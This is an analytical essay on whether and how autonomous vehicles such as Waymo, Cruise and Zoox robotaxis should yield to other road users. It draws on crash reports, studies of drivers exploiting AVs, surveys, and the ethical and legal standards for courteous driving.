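Only the Google car crashed because it expected another driver to give way. In the 2022 crash, the Cruise vehicle stopped mid-turn, partly to leave a path for the oncoming car, which was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone and using a lane for right turns and buses. The police considered the oncoming driver most at fault. Cruise called the case exceptional, the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic, but stopped making such turns until it had updated the software.

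The 2023 crash had little to do with anyone's social preferences. The bus was articulated, and its rear section hid the front section from the AV. The software kept predicting the movement of the hidden front section and so did not detect in time that the bus was slowing down.

Zoox's error was the reverse of Google's. Its robotaxi expected the other driver to go, but the driver yielded. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the company said the other car came to a full stop, "fully yielding to the Zoox robotaxi". According to the recall report, the cause was an "inaccurately confident prediction", which could lead the robotaxi to choose a path that left it unable to respond in time. Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph and updated the software on all 270 vehicles.

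This crash complicates the advice to assume that human drivers are selfish. Toghi and colleagues treat selfish drivers as a worst case, but the worst case depends on what the AV does next. An AV that stays in its lane and slows down early is safe whether the other driver goes or stops, but one that steers to pass behind a car it expects to pull out is in danger if that driver stops to let it pass.

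These reports cannot show how often AVs mispredict people, because most wrong predictions cause no crash and the companies describe their own failures. The outcome of a crash also reveals little about what the AV predicted. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes three recent crashes in which another car turned left across a Waymo's path. It also describes a May Mobility automated shuttle in Georgia that hit a car turning right across its lane. The company said the driver had to yield. The shuttle may have predicted that the driver would do so, or it may have predicted the turn and been unable to stop.

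### Drivers who go first because the car will stop

People also predict what AVs will do, and some say they use those predictions to get ahead. In a video described in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas, says she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when they have the right of way, because she knows they will stop. This is exploitation as defined earlier, but it is one person's anecdote in a video made to entertain, so it doesn't show how many drivers do the same.

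Hostility can look like exploitation of a robotaxi's caution. Understanding AI describes a crash in which an SUV cut in front of a Waymo and, when the Waymo stopped, reversed into it twice. The driver gained nothing obvious, so yielding less might not have prevented the crash.

The most direct measurement of cutting in is the 2-metre difference in gaps mentioned earlier. The gap is the distance between the back of the car moving in and the front of the vehicle behind it. The measurement comes from *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, which searched 25,906 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles.

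| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The difference in the median gap remained when the researchers compared only cut-ins where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. But the smallest gaps were rarer in front of the Waymos. If drivers were exploiting a car they trusted to brake, one might expect more of these gaps. The paper suggests that the AV's braking makes them less likely to last.

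The paper offers two explanations for the smaller median gap. Drivers may deliberately take gaps they would not take in front of a person, or they may feel safer because the AV brakes smoothly and reliably. The paper counts speed as evidence for deliberate exploitation, because the median driver who cut in was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven vehicle. But a faster car pulls away after it cuts in, and in about 91 per cent of these cut-ins the Waymo was not closing on the car in front. A smaller gap is less dangerous when the car behind is not closing, so the speeds fit ordinary, sensible lane changes at least as well as exploitation.

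The measurements also need checking. The median smallest distance during cut-ins in front of Waymos is 12.10 metres, larger than the median gap at the start. This is impossible if the researchers measured both as they describe. The totals also don't show whether drivers prefer to cut in front of AVs, because each scene has one recording AV and may have many human-driven vehicles.

The paper recommends that AVs keep at least 2 metres of extra space when another vehicle is in the next lane. Even if the 2-metre difference is real, this might make cutting in more common. The extra space would give the AV more time to brake, but it would also leave more room for another driver to move into.

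*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews a test by Rahmati and colleagues in which drivers felt more comfortable behind an automated Chevrolet Bolt than behind a human-driven car, and followed the Bolt more closely. Several studies of recorded traffic also found shorter following distances behind AVs, but Zhao and colleagues found them only among people who trusted the technology. Following closely is poor evidence of exploitation, because the driver behind takes nothing from the AV and has less time to react if it brakes.

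Rahmani and colleagues also report doubts about the recorded evidence. Jiao and colleagues point out that AVs collect these data from their own position on the road, that drivers differ from one another, and that AVs drive differently from people. A driver may follow an AV more closely because it moves more steadily rather than because it is an AV.

Rahmani and colleagues studied recordings of Waymo and Lyft AVs at junctions without traffic lights where no direction has priority. The AVs kept larger safety margins than human drivers, but their caution could create situations that human drivers did not expect. People also behaved more consistently towards AVs than towards one another. The two companies' vehicles drove noticeably differently, so a driver who learns what one company's AVs will tolerate may misjudge another's.

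The field evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in Rojas's video. Drivers seem to drive somewhat closer to AVs, but the recordings do not show that these drivers intend to take advantage of them.

### What giving way costs in crashes

If people follow AVs more closely, an AV that stops to let somebody in is more likely to be hit from behind. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. All involved driverless vehicles and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

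| What the Waymo was doing | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Half of these crashes happened while the Waymo was stopped where any driver should stop, so they are no argument against courtesy. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove at least 100 million miles in this period, which works out to at most about one serious rear-end crash while yielding per 17 million miles. But in one such crash, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car and later died in hospital.

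Six may be too high or too low as a count of crashes caused by altruism. An AV that stops for a pedestrian on a crossing is usually obeying the law, and a selfish AV would stop too. But some of the 13 moving Waymos may have slowed down to make room for someone, and a driver avoiding a stopped AV can crash into another vehicle.

Understanding AI found that when Waymos made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres after the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it, but just over two minutes later an SUV hit a pickup truck while trying to do the same, and the truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The Waymo had stopped because it could not continue, not to make room for anyone, and it put the people who had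 to drive around it at risk.

In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped on a pedestrian crossing to yield to a cyclist who was riding onto the crossing against a red light. The cyclist hit the side of the Waymo and went to hospital with minor injuries. Understanding AI suggests that the crash might not have happened if the Waymo had kept moving. A Zoox robotaxi likewise stopped on a crossing to yield to a driver turning left, and someone on a scooter swerved and hit its back corner. An AV that yields to one person still has to check whether it is blocking another.

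Unnecessary braking has also led to a recall. NHTSA began investigating Cruise in December 2022 after three crashes in which its vehicles braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind, and the other road user ran into them. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers its whole US fleet of 1,194 vehicles. It says the vehicles could brake unexpectedly when the software mispredicted a close follower's path, when the follower's closeness made the sensors less precise, or when the software reacted wrongly to a risk ahead. Cruise told the regulator that its vehicles did this much less often than human drivers. The braking resulted from errors in prediction and perception and did not give any other road user more room.

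In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined whether human drivers would have had more crashes than robotaxis. Their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people fail to report about half of all crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read 736 robotaxi crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

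By this test, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. The judgement about each crash was subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases as reportable, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

The figures for rear-end crashes between two vehicles are more relevant to giving way.

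| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

Every rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind, so human drivers hit others from behind at the same rate as they are hit. Waymos were in front in 13 of their 15 rear-end crashes. Being hit from behind therefore makes up a large share of Waymo's crashes partly because Waymos so rarely run into anyone else, which doesn't mean that people hit them from behind unusually often.

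The 40 per cent reduction is uncertain because it is based on only 13 crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 65 per cent below the human rate to 3 per cent above it. This is evidence against the idea that cautious driving has made Waymos much more likely to be hit from behind, but unnecessary stops could still have caused some of the 13 crashes.

The two sources measure different things, so their percentages cannot be combined. Rear-end hits on Waymos made up 62 per cent of the crashes in Understanding AI's review, while all front-to-rear crashes made up 30 per cent in the study by Teoh and colleagues. The review covers a later period, when some Waymos used freeways, and selects crashes by whether they involved an injury or an airbag deployment. Teoh and colleagues generally excluded crashes in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene, which may be common after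 rear-end collisions.

Neither source separates altruism from caution. Unlike some human drivers, a Waymo is also never drunk or looking at a phone, which may explain most of the 68 per cent. Its speed, its following distance and the streets it drives on matter too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers lacked the mileage figures to adjust for this. When a Waymo lets another car in, a crash report cannot show whether it did so for that driver's benefit or to avoid a collision.

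A company could separate the two by running the same software on the same streets with different weights on other people's delay. It would have to record each time the car gave way without needing to, how much time everyone gained or lost, and whether anyone behind it braked hard. These records would also show whether the drivers who benefited were the ones who cut in most aggressively.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

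In 2025 Waymo made its cars less deferential. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said the company needed this to expand its service in San Francisco, where streets get very busy, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

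Bindley compares the earlier Waymos to a polite person who is tired of being taken advantage of. Ludwick's reasons, however, concern the flow of traffic, and he does not mention exploitation. He gives the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. A human driver would cross a double yellow line to get round it, and Waymos now do the same. This saves time for the passengers and for everyone stuck behind the Waymo.

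Assertive driving can therefore be the altruistic choice. Suppose an AV could stop to let a driver out of a side road, which would save that driver 20 seconds but delay the AV and nine cars behind it by 3 seconds each. The delays would total 30 seconds, so an AV that weighted everyone's time equally would keep going. If only three cars were behind it, the delays would total 12 seconds and it would stop.

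Other changes that Bindley describes are harder to defend in this way. Marc Schreiber was walking across a crossing in front of a Waymo, which began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of the car. This startled him and saved the passengers perhaps a second. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents and said that Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, though those rules can conflict.

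Passengers and other road users had mixed reactions. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent rider, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they were not agile enough, and once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there, although they sometimes pass other cars more closely than she expects. Cossette Drossler, who lives in San Francisco, does not want to wait behind a Waymo that stops fully on an empty street, but she does not entirely trust one to judge when it is safe not to, and Schreiber preferred the stricter cars.

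The change could also discourage drivers like Rojas, whose method depends on the Waymo always stopping. InsideEVs quotes people in Austin who think the cars have become more aggressive, but these are casual impressions. Rahmani and colleagues used Waymo recordings from an edition released in April 2024, too early to show whether drivers treat the more assertive cars differently. The change also did not remove the problem of excess caution, since Understanding AI's review covers crashes from the months when people were already noticing the new style.

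Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that by 21 November 2026 Waymo's fleet was running mainly on local roads and minor state highways, after California banned it from freeways and the company suspended interstate driving nationwide. Regulators cited poor behaviour around closed lanes and construction zones, and an incident in which a Waymo tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing the traffic behind it. Hogan does not connect the restrictions with the move to more assertive driving.

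## Surveys, ethics and road rules: whose time a car may give away

When Waymo made its cars more assertive, it changed how much time its passengers and nearby drivers would gain or lose. Surveys can measure what people think of such decisions, but whether a company may make them is also a question of fairness and law.

### Willingness to bully an AV

*Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) describes a survey, published in 2020, in which Liu and colleagues asked 495 drivers in China and 503 in South Korea how likely they would be to do eleven aggressive things on the road. Some participants answered about an AV and others about a human driver. On average, people reported a greater intention to bully the AV.

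Liu defines "bullying" as improper or violent behaviour meant to cause damage or get in another vehicle's way, but the eleven items include overtaking a slow car on the right, which people might do to an AV simply because they expect it to stay slow. Respondents' general attitude towards AVs explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in their answers (r = −0.087), so making AVs more popular would probably do little to protect them.

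Liu's later findings are more mixed. In *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, 956 people watched a video of one car braking suddenly in front of another. They judged this less harshly when the questions reminded them that the car behind was an AV. In another survey, 622 people reported more anger at an AV than at a human driver for the same annoying behaviour. But when Liu and a colleague asked about courtesy and patience, people intended to be about as polite to AVs as to human-driven cars. Liu suggests that people may treat AVs worse only when somebody is already driving badly. If so, an AV that drives smoothly is less likely to be treated badly than one that irritates people by hesitating.

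By contrast, 194 drivers surveyed in Wuhan, a Chinese city with driverless taxis, reported slightly less aggression towards AVs than towards human drivers (He, Xia and Dai, 2025, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*). Their average score for changing lanes to get round a car in front that keeps yielding was 3.57 out of 5 if the car was an AV and 3.70 if a person was driving.

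These scores leave out everyone who answered 1 or 2, so they do not show how many drivers would wait patiently. The reported p-value of 0.043 is also odd, because the same test statistic from 194 people would give a value near 0.001. The researchers seem to have compared a few averages rather than individual drivers' answers. A paired comparison of the five published pairs of averages gives a p-value of about 0.08. The survey therefore does not confirm Liu's result, but it is too weak to overturn it.

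Ma and Zhang found that only aggressive drivers took advantage of AVs more than of human drivers. These drivers' odds of choosing the aggressive option were 2.6 times as high with an AV as with a human driver. The group had 12 members, and the difference between groups was not significant, so this is only weak evidence that exploitation comes from a minority.

This worry predates most robotaxi services. Experientia's *Study says aggressive drivers see autonomous cars as easy prey* describes a 2016 survey of about 12,000 people in 11 European countries. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Human drivers will probably bully self-driving cars*, 60 per cent worried that machines lacked the common sense to deal with human drivers. Few respondents can have encountered an AV, so the survey is evidence of what they expected, not of how they would drive today.

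### What passengers and buyers want

Robotaxi users complain about the cars' road etiquette as well as their speed. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one user noted that human drivers flash their headlights to say thank you and robotaxis do not. Another said that people see brake lights go off ahead and get ready to move. Users wanted cars to anticipate others in this way, because hesitation could stop a robotaxi from moving at all. A courteous car could satisfy them if it anticipates traffic well and doesn't wait for everybody.

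Passengers may also have a selfish reason to want a considerate car, because a pushy one could embarrass them in front of other drivers. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) set out survey questions on whether passengers would feel at ease with how others see their car, separate from questions on whether they would feel safe or frustrated.

The best-known evidence on buyers concerns a much larger sacrifice. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online US surveys about crashes in which somebody has to die. In one, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, of 451 people, average approval fell to 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

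People were much less keen to own such a car. The table gives the median likelihood of buying, out of 100.

| What the buyer considered | Likelihood of buying |
|---|---|
| A car that protects its passengers, with a family member on board | 50 |
| A car that minimises deaths, with a family member on board | 19 |
| A car free of government rules on sacrifice | 59 |
| A car that the government requires to minimise deaths | 21 |

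Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like other people's cars to make the sacrifice. They warn that a law requiring it could lead to more deaths overall by discouraging people from buying a safer kind of car. They also say that the gap in willingness to buy reflects public feeling at the very start of a new debate and may change.

These numbers should not be used to predict demand for a car that makes room at a merge. A parent who refuses to buy a car that might kill their child could easily accept one that gets home ten seconds later. Himmelreich (2018) also argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that crash dilemmas assume outcomes are certain, while real cars must act on probabilities, and that a small change in the situation can change the right answer. People's approval of self-sacrificing cars is therefore no evidence that they would approve of courteous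 ones either. The German survey by Krügel and Uhl, in which people accepted some risk to themselves for the sake of others, is closer to everyday driving.

The temptation to leave yielding to other people's cars might also apply to courtesy, but it should be weaker when yielding means losing seconds rather than a life.

### The argument for giving time away

Making room often inconveniences a driver only a little and helps the other driver more. A person who can do somebody a real favour with almost no inconvenience has a good reason to do it, and the same reason applies to whoever programs a car.

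Himmelreich adds that scale makes ordinary driving morally important. How one reasonable person approaches a crossing makes little difference overall, but a manufacturer's choice applies at every crossing to every car it programs. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips a day, and on each trip the car waits 3 seconds to save another driver 20. Its passengers would lose about 830 hours a day in total, and other drivers would gain about 5,600.

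Adding up seconds in this way is open to doubt. If 3 seconds are too few to matter to a passenger, 20 seconds may not matter much to the other driver, and even a million such gains may be trivial in total. The argument is stronger when one person has something serious at stake, such as a ramp driver who would otherwise have to stop and then pull out into fast traffic.

Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield varied with the age, race or income of the people involved. An AV that learned when to yield by copying such drivers could repeat their discrimination across a whole city. American law may add to the problem, because damages depend partly on the income a victim's dependants have lost. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to make cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. A company that claims to care about other road users would have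 to check that its cars treat them equally.

### The passenger did not consent

A taxi passenger also loses time when the driver lets another car in, and few people would say this wrongs the passenger. Passengers expect drivers to behave decently. But a taxi driver who learns that a passenger is late for a hospital appointment can stop being so generous, while an AV needs another way to find out that its passenger is in a hurry.

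The company could publish its policy, let riders choose a setting before the trip, or charge less for a more generous car, like the discounted detours in the routing models. However, if riders can choose, they may each pick the selfish setting and hope that others don't. Himmelreich discusses settings that would let people pay for priority in traffic, and treats how far to allow them as an ethical question. Such settings could let a rich passenger buy priority over a poorer driver who hadn't agreed to it.

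A low limit on how much time the car may give away, with an exception for urgent trips, would answer most of the objection. Passengers who know their car may give away ten seconds per trip have much less to complain about than if it could hold back traffic for as long as it takes to let another driver in. An empty robotaxi can give away more time because nobody on board is delayed, though its next passenger may be waiting.

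### The drivers behind pay as well

Drivers stuck behind a yielding AV lose time too, and they did not choose the car or its settings. Counting their delay in the AV's decision does not compensate them for it.

One reply is that people take turns, since the driver held up today will be let in tomorrow. This works only if the turns even out. A commuter who joins the motorway at a quiet ramp and passes a busy one every morning would be held up daily and almost never benefit. An AV could reduce this unfairness by letting in only one car per ramp, or by not letting a car in when anybody behind would lose more than a few seconds.

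Nobody has a right to a road on which the car in front never slows down, so an occasional short delay wrongs no one. A policy that delays the same people every day needs more justification. Himmelreich argues that AVs pose a political problem more than a moral one, because people disagree about values and have to live under the same rules. On this view, a company's idea of kindness is not enough to justify such a policy, and commuters should have some say in it.

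### Steering people may be manipulation

In the simulated merges, the guide AV deliberately slowed the cars behind it, so their drivers carried out a plan that nobody had told them about. This could be manipulation, but influence alone can't make it wrong, because all driving influences other drivers.

A better test is whether the manoeuvre would still work if the other driver understood it. Slowing down to open a gap passes, because a driver who knows about the ramp will still slow down when the AV does. Swerving towards someone's lane just to make them brake does not pass, because it works only while they believe the AV may enter their lane.

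A manoeuvre can be honest and still coercive, because a driver may know exactly why the guide AV is in the way and be unable to get past it. Defenders of speed limiters in ordinary cars argue that these devices take away no legal or moral freedom, since nobody is entitled to speed. That argument would support an AV that doesn't speed up for a speeding driver, but not one that holds up a lawful driver. Traffic lights also hold up lawful drivers, but a public authority installs them and is accountable for them.

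*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) notes that every strategy proposed for coordinating people and AVs compromises values such as safety, democracy or accountability. An AV can limit the harm to these values by slowing only briefly and leaving the next lane open, so that the people behind can choose to pass.

### Yielding rewards pushy drivers

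When an AV gives way to a driver who pushes in, the driver who waited politely gets nothing. The pushy driver also learns that pushing works. One participant in the bridge experiment by Cooper and colleagues realised that the AV would always reverse and wrote, "I used it to my advantage." The researchers expected such bullying to continue indefinitely if the AV never responded. People might also start treating one another this way. Auto Dealer Today's *Pushy Driving Contagious* (2025) reports that AAA, the American motoring organisation, found that aggressive driving leads to more aggressive driving.

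The best reply is that an AV can decide whether to make room based on need rather than pushing. A driver on a ramp needs room because the lane is ending, and if the AV opens a gap early, that driver has no reason to push. The AV can also decline to make room for a driver who races down a closing lane to jump the queue, although it cannot always tell the two kinds of driver apart.

If the queue-jumper moves over anyway, even a selfish AV would brake, so altruism makes the problem worse only when the AV gives a pushy driver more room than safety requires.

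### Fixed rules instead of altruism

An AV could also put no weight on other people's welfare and follow fixed rules. It would respect right of way, never count on others to respect it, and make room only when it is safe. Passengers and other drivers could learn these rules in advance, and the AV would not need to know anyone's SVO.

The best-known formal version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published in 2017 by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. One of its rules is that right of way is given, not taken. An AV without priority must not force its way in, and one with priority must still brake for a driver who fails to yield if braking can prevent a crash.

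RSS also sets a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane:

minimum gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

The car behind travels at speed v and the car in front at speed u. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front may brake as hard as B. With both cars travelling at 25 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is about 58 metres. The desired gap for the simulated humans in the 2021 merges was only 13.5 metres at that speed.

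An AV that keeps a 58-metre gap leaves room for the ramp car without any altruism. Once that car merges, the AV has to drop back to restore the gap, which delays its passengers and opens a space for the next driver.

RSS therefore requires an AV to give way to prevent a crash, but not to save somebody time. It permits courtesy as long as the AV keeps a safe distance from other cars. This limits how much AVs can help by speeding up to open a gap behind them, because they may get too close to the car ahead. RSS also makes some assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the car in front can brake, because no car could safely move without them.

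Fixed rules can fail at a crowded merge. If the main road has priority and every AV keeps its place, the ramp car may get stuck, which is the problem altruism was meant to solve. Designers could add a rule that an AV lets in one car whose lane is ending if nobody behind has to brake hard. German law already has a similar rule for lanes that end. Drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time, just before the road narrows. The rule does not cover cars joining an autobahn from a ramp, because traffic on the main carriageway has priority there.

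### Legal standards

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles intended to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

This standard concerns safety, so it does not require an AV to give up its passengers' time, but it permits courtesy, since careful and competent drivers often let people in. Older traffic law sets some of the limits by making it an offence to drive without reasonable consideration for others. Examples in prosecutors' guidance include misusing a lane to jump a queue and braking or driving slowly without good cause. An AV could fall short of this requirement by never considering anyone else, or by repeatedly stopping to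 let people in while a line of drivers waited behind it.

UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. It forbids the system to cause any crash that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help judge which crashes are preventable when another car cuts in, it describes a model human driver who takes 0.75 seconds to respond and then brakes at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). If that driver could have avoided the crash, the system should avoid it too, even if the other car had no right to cut in. As with RSS, the duty to give way is based on safety, not concern for the other driver's journey.

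The UN forum that writes these regulations planned to adopt a broader one, covering automated driving systems in general, in June 2026. The draft also uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. Guidelines the forum adopted in 2024 add that an automated vehicle should adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting the flow. Slowing briefly for a car joining from a ramp is compatible with that, but stopping on a busy motorway to let someone in usually would not be.
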